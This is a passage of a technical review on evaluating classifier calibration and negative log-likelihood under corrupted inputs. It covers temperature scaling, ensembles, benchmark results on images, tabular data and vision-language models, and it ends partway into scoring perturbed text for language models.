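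Guo, Pleiss and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on CIFAR-100 in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), where a network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while it was overfitting to NLL. Two versions of one network can therefore differ in raw NLL largely because one trained for longer. Berta and colleagues recommend keeping the version with the lowest validation loss after recalibration. This helped on most of the larger tabular datasets they tried, but the results were less clear on small or easy ones.

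### Temperature scaling

The usual family of remappings has a single parameter, the temperature T. It divides every logit by T before the softmax:

p_T(k | x) = exp(z_k/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the logits for a set of labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Find the T that gives the lowest NLL on those cases.
3. Divide the logits of every test case by this T.

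Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. Any positive temperature keeps the logits in the same order, so the top-ranked class and the accuracy stay the same. If only the probabilities are available, their logarithms can replace the logits and give the same result.

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the NLL of a 110-layer ResNet from 1.498 to 1.044 and its ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while the error rate stayed at 27.8%. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration. However, in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated.

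Fitting the temperature T is easy because the NLL is a convex function of 1/T. Mattei and Loureiro show that it has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one calibration case wrong. At that minimum, the observed NLL equals the average entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, which is the NLL we would expect if those probabilities were correct. In the sensor example, a model that predicts 0.95 has an entropy of 0.199, but its observed NLL on noisy readings is 0.729, so the temperature must rise.

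The best temperature turns 0.95 into 0.77. The log-odds of these probabilities are 2.944 and 1.208, so

T = 2.944/1.208 ≈ 2.44.

Temperature scaling lowers the NLL from 0.729 to 0.539, which now matches the entropy of the predictions. This removes all 0.189 nats of calibration error.

If the model makes no mistakes on the calibration cases, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes every prediction certain. This can easily happen on clean data. A model with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of getting all 100 random calibration cases right, and with a temperature of zero, its first mistake on noisy inputs would make its NLL infinite. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies: forbidding temperatures below 1, or slightly smoothing the fit.

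### Comparing models at their best temperature

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each model's optimal temperature. They call the log-likelihood at this temperature the calibrated log-likelihood, and its negative is the NLL after temperature scaling. Training leaves each network at an arbitrary level of confidence, which the temperature, a single fitted number, can correct. Without that correction, a comparison may mostly show which network happened to end up closer to the right level.

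Their main example uses ensembles of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. In one version, every network receives the same central crop of the image. In the other, each network receives a different random crop, which may also be mirrored. Random crops worsened the log-likelihood before temperature scaling but improved it afterwards. For 50 networks, the calibrated NLL was 0.739 with random crops and 0.788 without, and the error rate was 19.4% against 20.6%. The unscaled scores had favoured the less accurate ensemble because the networks' temperature was nearly right for central crops but not for random ones. With only five networks, however, random crops still gave a worse calibrated NLL, 0.855 against 0.823.

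The temperature and the score must come from different cases, or the score will look slightly too good. Setting aside part of the training data to fit the temperature makes the model hard to compare with published models that trained on all of it. Ashukha and colleagues use "test-time cross-validation" instead. They split the test set into two halves, fit the temperature on each half and score the other half with it. They average the results over five random splits. On a perturbed test, all copies of a photograph should go into the same half.

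A drawback of the calibrated score is that it provides less information beyond accuracy than the unscaled score does. Across the models that Ashukha and colleagues tested, log-likelihood's correlation with accuracy was above 0.86 before scaling and above 0.95 after. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports results with and without scaling because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration.

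### Three scores for a perturbed test

Ashukha and colleagues limited their advice to test data that resembles the training data. With perturbed test data, "the optimal temperature" could mean the best temperature for clean inputs or for perturbed ones.

A temperature fitted on clean data shows what a user could achieve without labelled examples of the noise. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, take this approach with satellite images, fitting each temperature on 400 clean images and never refitting it on corrupted ones.

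Fitting a temperature on labelled perturbed data shows how much of the loss comes from a wrong overall level of confidence. This breaks the rule against tuning on the test corruptions, so the resulting score should be used to diagnose a model and not to rank it against other models, unless the user can collect and label noisy inputs before deployment.

The tester should report the NLL on perturbed inputs three times: raw, with the clean-fitted temperature and with the perturbed-fitted temperature. Here are the three scores for three models that all follow the faulty sensor and differ only in their confidence:

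| Confidence | Raw NLL | Clean-fitted | Perturbed-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.539 | 0.729 | 0.539 |
| 0.95 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.539 |
| 0.999 | 1.590 | 0.729 | 0.539 |

The raw scores differ by a factor of three, although all three models contain the same information. This supports Ashukha and colleagues' case for scaling. But a user with only clean calibration data would get 0.729 from any of them, not 0.539.

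The three scores can form several patterns:

- **All three are about equal.** The overall level of confidence is right for the noisy inputs. The remaining loss comes from missing information or from errors that a single temperature cannot correct.
- **The raw score is high and the two fitted scores are about equal.** The model was already overconfident or underconfident on clean inputs, to about the same degree. A clean-fitted temperature is enough. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, report a case like this for misspelt French, where the temperatures fitted on original and altered inputs were similar.
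- **The raw and clean-fitted scores are about equal, and the perturbed-fitted score is lower.** The model's confidence is right on clean inputs but wrong on noisy ones, as with the 0.95 model. Clean data cannot reveal the problem. The user needs labelled noisy data or a model that lowers its confidence when the input is noisy.
- **The scores fall at each step.** The model was overconfident to begin with and noise makes it worse, as with the 0.999 model. Clean calibration removes only part of the excess. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that standard scaling often helps on a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, but much less under severe corruption, judged by ECE.
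- **The clean-fitted score is higher than the raw score.** Clean calibration does harm. The 0.77 model is underconfident on clean readings, so fitting raises its confidence to 0.95, which is too high for the noisy ones. The opposite can also happen, if a model is overconfident on clean inputs but not on noisy ones.

The perturbed-fitted score should never be clearly the highest, because T = 1 and the clean-fitted temperature were also available in the fit. If it is, the cause is probably a programming error or too little data. The perturbed-fitted score also should not be much above ln K for K classes, because a very high temperature turns every prediction into a uniform guess. A score close to ln K means scaling can extract almost no information from the model's probabilities. The tester should also report the fitted temperatures, since they show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

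The two fitted scores can rank models differently. Suppose another model is right on 85% of clean inputs and 75% of noisy ones, and always has a confidence of 0.85. Both this model and the 0.95 model are calibrated on clean data, so fitting the temperature on clean data leaves them unchanged. On noisy inputs, the 0.85 model then scores 0.596 and the 0.95 model scores 0.729. With temperatures fitted on perturbed data, the order reverses, and the scores are 0.562 for the 0.85 model and 0.539 for the 0.95 model. For someone who will use the probabilities, the 0.85 model is the better choice if only clean calibration data is available, even though it is less accurate, but the 0.95 model is better if labelled noisy inputs are available.

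A tester must also choose between one temperature for the whole perturbed test and a separate one for each severity. Suppose half of the sensor readings are clean and half come from the faulty sensor. The best single confidence is 0.86, which gives an NLL of 0.405. Separate temperatures would give confidences of 0.95 and 0.77, and an average NLL of 0.369. The second NLL is lower partly because the tester knew which readings were noisy. That information might not be available in deployment, so the report should state which method the tester used.

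### What one temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling makes all predictions more extreme or all less extreme, so it cannot correct a bias towards one class. Suppose dim lighting makes a classifier favour "dog" over "cat". Half of its predictions are "dog" and half are "cat", all with a confidence of 0.9, but the dog predictions are right 66% of the time and the cat predictions 98%. The raw NLL is 0.501. The best temperature lowers every confidence to 0.82, which reduces the NLL to 0.471. Changing the confidence to 0.66 for dog predictions and 0.98 for cat predictions would reduce it to 0.370. The difference of 0.102 nats between the last two scores is calibration error, but an estimate based on temperature scaling would count it as refinement error.

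Vector scaling can correct this bias. It gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so it can handle what *probly* (2026), a paper about a software library for uncertainty, calls class-dependent miscalibration. Matrix scaling also lets each adjusted logit depend on all the original logits. Both methods can change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only such linear method that never does.

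The extra parameters also need more data. Matrix scaling for 100 classes has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues fitted them on 5,000 images. For the CIFAR-100 network described above, matrix scaling raised the NLL from 1.498 to 2.564 and the error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%. Vector scaling, with an NLL of 1.049, did about as well as a single temperature. Mattei and Loureiro review later work that found matrix scaling can compete with temperature scaling if the fit is carefully restrained. Guo and colleagues' calibration and test images came from the same source, so their result does not show that one temperature is enough when noise affects some classes more than others. A tester who suspects this can fit vector scaling on the perturbed data as a fourth score.

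No fixed remapping can remove some parts of the loss, such as the grouping loss of the sensor model that ignores the warning light. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of degraded images, gives a similar explanation for its negative result with temperature scaling, which "cannot create discriminative signal where none exists". Some newer methods use a neural network to choose a different temperature for each input. Such a method could learn to raise the temperature when the light is on, and so remove some of the grouping loss.

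### When NLL and ECE disagree

Temperature scaling can lower the NLL while raising the ECE. Suppose a two-class model receives 90 slightly noisy photographs and 10 badly corrupted ones. On the first group, its confidence is 0.8 and it is right 80% of the time. On the second, its confidence is 0.999 and it is right 70% of the time. The best temperature for all 100 photographs is about 2.16:

| | Raw | Scaled |
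|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 90 | 0.800 | 0.655 |
| Confidence on the 10 | 0.999 | 0.961 |
| NLL | 0.658 | 0.596 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.030 | 0.156 |

Scaling lowers the NLL by greatly reducing the penalty for errors on the 10 corrupted photographs. But it also makes the model underconfident on the other 90, where its confidence had been exactly right, so the ECE rises fivefold. ECE weights all photographs equally, whereas in the fit, a photograph's influence on the temperature also depends on the size of its log-odds, which are five times as large for the corrupted photographs as for the others.

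The scaled model is better for a user who could be badly harmed by a near-certain prediction that turns out wrong, while the raw model is better for someone who mostly acts on the 0.8 predictions. Neither is close to the best remapping, which would predict 0.8 for the first group and 0.7 for the second, giving an NLL of 0.511 and an ECE of zero. No temperature can produce this remapping, because it would have to reverse which group gets the more confident predictions.

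Guo and colleagues' results show a small disagreement of this kind on Reuters news articles, where scaling lowered the NLL from 0.1020 to 0.0994 but raised the ECE from 0.85% to 0.91%. They note that their choice of bins or data split could explain the higher ECE.

Histogram binning, another recalibration method, replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. In their results, it lowered the ECE of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 5.5% to 4.4% but raised its NLL from 0.896 to 1.451. It changed many of the predicted classes, which raised the error rate from 22% to 48%. The ECE could still improve because confidence fell along with accuracy.

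## Results for image and tabular classifiers

Corruption raises the NLL of nearly every classifier in the experiments below, though ensembles usually limit the rise. A temperature fitted on clean data helps some models and harms others. Accuracy, the Brier score and ECE often rank the models differently than NLL does.

### The 2019 benchmark

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first rigorous large-scale comparison of probabilistic classifiers on shifted data. They compared a single ordinary network with several alternatives:

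- **Temperature scaling**, with the temperature fitted on clean validation data.
- **Dropout**, which averages many predictions from one network, each made with random parts switched off.
- **An ensemble**, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points.
- **Stochastic variational inference (SVI)**, which learns a probability distribution for each weight in the network instead of a single value.
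- **Last-layer versions** of dropout and SVI, which are cheaper because they treat only the final layer this way.

The image tests used a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. Each network classified 80 corrupted versions of its test set, made from 16 corruption types at five severities.

The tabular test was to predict whether a user clicked on an online advertisement, using the Criteo dataset of 37 million records with 13 numerical and 26 categorical columns. Ovadia and colleagues gave each categorical entry the same probability of being replaced by a random token, and raised that probability to make the shift stronger. This roughly imitates how categories appear and disappear over time in the data a deployed model receives.

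The median NLLs over the corrupted versions were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 | 2.912 | 0.788 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.871 | 2.837 | 0.829 |
| Dropout | 0.771 | 3.046 | 0.577 |
| Last-layer dropout | 1.086 | 2.858 | 0.600 |
| SVI | 0.823 | not run | 7.479 |
| Last-layer SVI | 1.158 | 3.504 | 0.633 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.653 | 2.446 | 0.552 |

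The ensemble has the lowest median in every column. On both image datasets, its median is about 0.47 nats lower than the single network's. Temperature scaling closes 0.249 nats of that gap on CIFAR-10 but only 0.075 on ImageNet. Differences between medians are a rough guide, but they suggest that the small CIFAR-10 network's excess loss came largely from its overall level of confidence, while the ImageNet ensemble also separated the classes better.

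An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage could come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training single networks with twice as many filters. Under medium and strong corruption, these were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals. Five members were enough for most of the ensemble's benefit, which matters because running an ensemble takes as much computation as running all its members.

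The NLL quartile labels for CIFAR-10 in the paper's appendix appear to be reversed. For the single network, the appendix gives a 25th percentile of 2.356 and a 75th percentile of 0.578, and the same happens for all seven methods. The Brier score and ECE quartiles for the same networks are in the normal order, as are the NLL quartiles for the other two datasets. The medians are unaffected.

With the labels swapped back, the single network's NLL was 2.356 or more on about a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, which is worse than the 2.303 of a uniform guess. Its Brier score at the same percentile was 0.747, better than the 0.9 of a uniform guess, so the network was still getting useful information from the images. Its confident errors raised its NLL by more than that information lowered it.

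### Better calibration with a worse NLL

On ImageNet, dropout had a better median ECE than the single network, 0.043 against 0.102, but did worse on both proper scores, with an NLL of 3.046 against 2.912 and a Brier score of 0.754 against 0.733. The likely explanation is that dropout's confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but its probabilities separated the right class from the wrong ones less well.

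Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout "consistently performed better than temperature scaling and last layer methods" on the image data. In their ImageNet tables, this holds for ECE but not for NLL or the Brier score, on which temperature scaling and last-layer dropout both did better than full dropout.

Mahfoozi and colleagues found a similar conflict in 2026 with small transformers on CIFAR-10-C. One of their models, SGPA, replaces the standard attention mechanism with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction. SGPA had a lower ECE than the plain transformer at every severity, but also a higher NLL:

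| Severity | Plain: accuracy | Plain: ECE | Plain: NLL | SGPA: accuracy | SGPA: ECE | SGPA: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.5% | 0.065 | 0.837 | 66.5% | 0.025 | 0.948 |
| 1 | 68.1% | 0.079 | 0.946 | 61.3% | 0.055 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 60.5% | 0.131 | 1.238 | 53.0% | 0.104 | 1.396 |
| 5 | 50.3% | 0.209 | 1.718 | 44.1% | 0.161 | 1.770 |

SGPA is better calibrated than the plain transformer, but it is less accurate at every severity and its NLL is higher. The NLL gap shrinks from 0.165 nats at severity 1 to 0.052 at severity 5, as the plain transformer's overconfidence adds more to its NLL. Mahfoozi and colleagues' own model, RFF-GPA, beats the plain transformer on all three measures at every severity.

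### Click prediction with scrambled categories

About a quarter of the Criteo records are clicks, so a constant forecast of 25% would have an NLL of about 0.562 however badly the columns were scrambled. Of the seven methods, only the ensemble had a lower median NLL, and only by 0.01 nats. The single network's NLL was about 0.5 on clean data, but its 25th percentile on the scrambled datasets was 0.581, so it did worse than the constant forecast on at least three quarters of them.

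Scrambling destroys information in the inputs, but a constant forecast doesn't use them, so the lowest possible NLL is no higher than that forecast's. The single network's median NLL was 0.788 nats, which is 0.226 above the constant forecast's, so at least that much was avoidable. The network did worse because it still treated random tokens as evidence.

Temperature scaling worsened both the median NLL, from 0.788 to 0.829, and the median ECE, from 0.097 to 0.113. The network was probably slightly underconfident on clean records, so the fitted temperature made its predictions more extreme.

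The SVI model's NLL of 7.479 is consistent with its Brier score of 0.512, although it looks like a misprint. The two scores could both come from a model that gives every record a click probability of almost zero. Such a model's Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, would be twice the click rate, so a click rate of 25.6% would give exactly 0.512. Its ECE would be close to 0.256, and the reported value is 0.254. All three quartiles of the SVI model's NLL are also identical, as they would be for a model that ignores the scrambled columns.

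If this reading is right, the whole NLL comes from the clicks, at about 29 nats each. The model would then be assigning a probability of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹³ to something that happens a quarter of the time. The SVI model's Brier score is about a third higher than the single network's 0.385, while its NLL is more than nine times as high. Ovadia and colleagues said the model was hard to train and left it out of their main figure for this dataset.

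Full dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categorical entries were randomized. The ensemble was best at most of the lower levels, so the choice between them would depend on how much the categories are expected to change.

### Why averaging probabilities helps

Part of the ensemble's advantage is guaranteed by mathematics. Suppose M models give the true class the probabilities p₁, …, p_M. The function −ln is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

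−ln[(p₁ + … + p_M)/M] ≤ (−ln p₁ − … − ln p_M)/M.

The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average loss of the members. The inequality holds for every test case, so it also holds for the mean over any test set, clean or corrupted. The two sides are equal only when all members give the true class the same probability.

Take two models, H and J, and two photographs. H gives the right answer 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, and J does the opposite:

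| | H | J | Average of the two losses | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1: probability of the truth | 0.9 | 0.1 | | 0.5 |
| Photograph 1: loss | 0.105 | 2.303 | 1.204 | 0.693 |
| Photograph 2: probability of the truth | 0.1 | 0.9 | | 0.5 |
| Photograph 2: loss | 2.303 | 0.105 | 1.204 | 0.693 |

The ensemble's NLL is 0.693, while each model's is 1.204. Averaging saves 0.511 nats because it limits the damage from each model's confident mistake.

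Despite this guarantee, an ensemble can have a higher loss than its best member. On the first photograph alone, H's loss is 0.105 and the ensemble's is 0.693. The guarantee also does not cover accuracy. Suppose H gives the true class of a two-class photograph a probability of 0.6 and J gives it 0.1. The average is 0.35, so the ensemble is wrong although H is right, but its loss of 1.050 is still lower than the members' average of 1.407. The Brier score has the same guarantee as NLL because it is also convex in the probabilities, but ECE does not.

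Some software averages the models' logits instead of their probabilities. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each class and dividing by the sum of those means, Z, so that the results add up to one. The loss on each case is then the members' average loss plus ln Z. A geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary mean, so Z is at most 1, ln Z is never positive, and averaging logits also guarantees a loss no higher than the members' average. For H and J on either photograph, with two classes, Z is 0.6 and the loss is again 0.511 nats below the average.

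How much an ensemble reduces negative log-likelihood depends on how much its networks disagree. If corruption makes separately trained networks disagree more, an ensemble should improve the score more on corrupted images than on clean ones, as it does in the next experiment.

### A pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet-C

*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Suteu and Şerban, 2026) tests ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. It compares a single network with three ensembles of four members each. The deep ensemble has four separately fine-tuned copies of the whole network. The LoRA ensemble has one frozen network with four sets of small added weight matrices. The third ensemble, σN-Ens, is the paper's own method. Its members share nearly all weights and differ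 mainly in how strongly they use each internal feature.

The NLLs below are averages over the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types and three training runs:

| | Single | Deep ensemble | LoRA ensemble | σN-Ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.671 | 0.593 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| Severity 1 | 1.043 | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Severity 2 | 1.367 | 1.201 | 1.222 | 1.294 |
| Severity 3 | 1.666 | 1.459 | 1.458 | 1.583 |
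| Severity 4 | 2.257 | 1.975 | 1.908 | 2.135 |
| Severity 5 | 3.190 | 2.833 | 2.717 | 3.015 |
| Accuracy at severity 5 | 39.9% | 43.9% | 46.0% | 41.5% |
| ECE at severity 5 | 9.6% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

The single network's NLL triples between corruption severities 1 and 5. The deep ensemble's NLL is lower, and the gap grows from 0.078 nats on clean images to 0.120 at severity 1 and 0.357 at severity 5. The single network uses the same training recipe as the ensemble's members, so the gap is approximately the reduction in NLL due to Jensen's inequality.

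At severity 5, the LoRA ensemble has the best NLL and accuracy, but its ECE is about five times the deep ensemble's. Someone choosing by ECE alone would pick the deep ensemble, or even σN-Ens, whose NLL is 0.298 nats worse than the LoRA ensemble's.

The deep ensemble's ECE also shows that overall overconfidence may account for little of a high NLL. At severity 5, the ensemble's NLL is 2.833 even though its average confidence is within about a percentage point of its accuracy. Some calibration error may remain, because ECE ignores how the model divides probability among the lower-ranked classes. But most of the loss probably comes from images in which the ensemble cannot identify the object, and temperature scaling would not help with those.

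When the researchers repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, ranking the four models by clean NLL would have been misleading about their performance on corrupted images. The LoRA ensemble had the worst clean NLL, 0.336 against 0.317 for the single network. At corruption severity 5 it had the best, 1.757 against 1.861 for the deep ensemble and 2.195 for the single network, even though its accuracy was the lowest, at 59.4%. Its ECE fell from 7.7% at severity 1 to 3.4% at severity 5, while the other three became much worse calibrated. It was probably underconfident on clean images, and its low confidence became appropriate as the images got harder, as with the sensor model that always predicted 0.77.

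These comparisons have some limits. All the ensembles started from the same pretrained network, so even the deep ensemble's members are not fully independent. Suteu and Şerban also used one training recipe for all methods, including the LoRA ensemble, whose inventors used 16 members and different settings. The LoRA ensemble's NLL on clean ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.124 over three runs, far larger than any gap between the methods, so at least one run probably went badly.

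The deep ensemble stores 346 million parameters, compared with 91 million for the LoRA ensemble, 89 million for σN-Ens and 87 million for a single network. All three ensembles need about four times the single network's computation for each image because every member makes its own prediction.

The best ensemble also depends on the network. Suteu and Şerban trained convolutional networks from scratch on CIFAR-100 and included Packed Ensembles, which divide one network's channels among the members. At severity 5 with a ResNet-50, Packed Ensembles had the best NLL of four ensemble types (3.135, against 3.280 for a deep ensemble). With a WideResNet, they had the worst (2.960, against 2.501 for a deep ensemble and 1.992 for σN-Ens). A tester should therefore compare ensemble methods on the network that will be deployed.

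### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues ran a broader study in August 2026. They trained a simple linear classifier on features from 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features, and left the encoders themselves unchanged. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and the last was a baseline with random filters. The classification tests covered four datasets with 10 to 45 classes each.

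The researchers corrupted the images with clouds and their shadows, sensor noise, or motion blur, each at five severities. Accuracy averaged over the 16 encoders fell sharply, especially under noise, and ECE rose:

| | Accuracy, all encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
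| Noise, severity 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Noise, severity 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Blur, severity 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur, severity 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Random guessing would average about 7% accuracy over the four datasets, so the strongest noise leaves almost nothing the classifiers can use. Cloud at severity 5 covers the whole image and probably removes some of the information about the label.

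Nearly all the models became more overconfident as corruption increased. At cloud severity 5, the average ECE over all encoders was about 0.50, which implies an average confidence of roughly 65% when only 15% of the answers were right. Lost information does not explain this ECE, because a calibrated model would lower its confidence when the input contained less information.

Encoders trained on satellite images were more overconfident on average than those trained on photographs, for every corruption and severity, and no more accurate, although they might be expected to cope better with clouds. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' features changed less when the image was corrupted. On a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, they averaged 0.82, against 0.61 for the photograph encoders. If the features barely change, the confidence of the classifier that uses them is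 unlikely to fall much.

The evidence for that explanation is a correlation across a few encoders, which also differ in size, design and training method. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least prone to confident errors on strongly altered images. Testing the explanation would require encoders that differ only in their training images.

The overconfidence also makes it harder to choose which images a person should review. On clean data, discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as corruption increased, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative.

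### Rankings that do not survive corruption

Lehmann and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well the ranking of models on clean inputs predicts their ranking on corrupted inputs. τ is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the chance that a random pair of models keeps its order is (1 + τ)/2.

For accuracy, τ between clean images and cloud severity 3 was 0.39, so about 70% of pairs kept their order. For ECE it was 0.07, or about 54% of pairs, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Under sensor noise, even the accuracy ranking was not preserved, with a τ of 0.05 at severity 3 and −0.13 at severity 5.

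The ECE rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5 agreed much better, with a τ of 0.72. Testing on moderately cloudy images would therefore predict the ranking under heavy cloud far better than testing on clean images. Each τ is imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but agreement with the clean ranking declined with severity for all three corruptions.

These rankings use accuracy and ECE, so they do not directly show how an NLL ranking would change. The CIFAR-100 result for the LoRA ensemble suggests that NLL on clean inputs can be an equally poor guide.

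### How one encoder changed the average NLL

Lehmann and colleagues report that at cloud severity 5, temperatures fitted on clean images still improved NLL, although they had already begun to worsen ECE by severity 4. Their table of changes for individual encoders explains much of this. Negative numbers are improvements:

| Encoder, cloud severity 5 | Change in NLL | Change in ECE | Change in Brier score |
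|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-v2-300 | −4.936 | −0.057 | −0.080 |
| OLMo-Base | −0.875 | −0.025 | −0.031 |
| ConvNeXt-L | −0.487 | +0.001 | −0.013 |
| ViT-L/16 | −0.104 | +0.011 | +0.003 |
| Swin-Tiny | +0.517 | +0.083 | +0.077 |
| Panopticon | +0.895 | +0.039 | +0.043 |
| Mean of all 16 | −0.314 | +0.010 | +0.006 |
| Mean without Prithvi | −0.006 | +0.014 | +0.012 |

Under heavy cloud, temperature scaling improves the average NLL across encoders, but not the NLL of a typical encoder. Almost all of the average improvement comes from Prithvi. Without it, the mean change is −0.006 nats, and eight of the 16 encoders had a worse NLL after scaling.

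Scaling lowered Prithvi's NLL by more than the roughly 2.81 nats that a uniform guess would average over the four datasets. Its raw NLL must therefore have been far worse than that of a uniform guess.

Such a large fall in NLL can leave ECE almost unchanged. If a classifier is wrong and the logit of its chosen class is 20 above that of the true class, its loss is about 20 nats. A temperature of 1.3 reduces the gap to 15.4 and lowers the loss by 4.6 nats, but the model's confidence is still above 99.9999%. ECE compares only confidence and accuracy, so it barely changes. Prithvi's ECE fell by 0.057 from 0.70.

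The encoders that temperature scaling harmed were probably underconfident on clean images. Swin-Tiny had the highest clean ECE of the 16 encoders, 0.064, but the lowest ECE at cloud severity 3, 0.09, as one would expect if its low confidence matched its accuracy on cloudy images. A temperature fitted on clean images would have removed that underconfidence. After scaling, its ECE at severity 3 rose by 0.069.

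A study that averages NLL over models should therefore also report the median change or the number of models that improved. The median change here is −0.028 nats, which correctly indicates that scaling made little difference overall.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried ensembles of five linear classifiers on the same encoder. The ensembles improved NLL at cloud severity 5 for 12 of the 15 encoders, and the average improvement over all 15 was 0.776 nats. Most of this improvement again came from two encoders, OLMo-Base (4.672 nats) and Prithvi (3.293 nats). For Prithvi, however, the ensemble made the Brier score worse by 0.066 and ECE worse by 0.027.

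For ConvNeXt-L, the ensemble's NLL was 0.801 nats higher than that of a single classifier, which Lehmann and colleagues had trained using a different optimisation method. This is consistent with Jensen's inequality, which relates an ensemble's NLL only to that of its own members. Those members may all have been worse than the single classifier.

A third remedy, replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but raised it from about 0.036 to 0.108 on clean images. Its value depends on how often the user expects clouds.

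### Recent results for tabular data

Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, report NLL for both images and tables. Their method, NeSCal, adds a penalty during training when a network gives different predictions to examples that it represents similarly. The tabular results are for clean data, but they show how tabular networks differ from image networks before any noise is added:

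| Dataset | Ordinary training | After temperature scaling | Focal loss | Focal loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (WideResNet) | 0.879 | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| Helena (table) | 2.565 | 2.562 | 2.591 | 2.591 |
| Jannis (table) | 0.713 | 0.712 | 0.796 | 0.758 |
| Covertype (table) | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.365 | 0.293 |

Temperature scaling lowers NLL by 0.072 nats on CIFAR-100 but by at most 0.004 on the three tabular datasets, so the overall confidence of the tabular networks was already about right. Focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, lowers NLL on the images but raises it on all three tabular datasets. This increase remains after temperature scaling. A method that reduces overconfidence in image classifiers can therefore make a tabular classifier worse, even on clean data.

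A well-calibrated tabular network may still fail when its inputs change, as happened with the scrambled Criteo data. A tester could remove or shuffle entries in the three tables and compare each network's NLL with the NLL from always predicting the class frequencies.

On corrupted images, NeSCal improved both NLL and ECE over ordinary training in four of five settings. When Horowitz and Gal instead added errors to the labels, NeSCal improved ECE in all four conditions but NLL in only one.

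### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of these models on 849 multiple-choice questions, with 19 types of image corruption at five severities. They kept the question and answer options fixed and recorded the probability the model gave each option before and after corruption.

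Average accuracy fell by 4 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate model on clean inputs, fell the most, from 66.7% to 55.2%. These drops are larger than a typical set of questions would show, because the researchers selected questions whose answers changed under corruption.

Accuracy also hides changes in opposite directions. Over all models and corruptions, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Another 39.9% stayed right, but with slightly lower confidence on average.

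Sui and colleagues summarise the change in probabilities with their own Robustness Alignment Score, where higher is better. The score is based on the distance between a model's confidence and 1 if its answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. It also applies one penalty when a model becomes more certain but less well aligned with the truth, and another when it becomes better aligned but less certain.

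This score can reward false certainty. Take a model that answers two-option questions with 77% accuracy and a confidence of 0.77. Suppose corruption leaves its answers unchanged but raises its confidence to 1. For each right answer it gains 0.23. For each wrong answer it loses 0.23 and pays a penalty of 0.179. The expected score is

0.77 × 0.23 − 0.23 × 0.409 = +0.083,

so the model appears to have become more reliable. Its NLL goes from 0.539 to infinity. The option probabilities that Sui and colleagues collected are all that is needed to calculate NLL as well, and reporting it beside their score would expose this kind of failure.

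## Scoring language models on perturbed text

A language model splits text into tokens and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. A tester who adds typos to a prompt can therefore compute NLL for either the altered prompt or the expected answer. A single typo can change one score far more than the other.

### The altered text or the answer to it

For an altered text x̃ made of tokens t₁, …, t_N and a correct answer y, the two scores are

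text score: −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),
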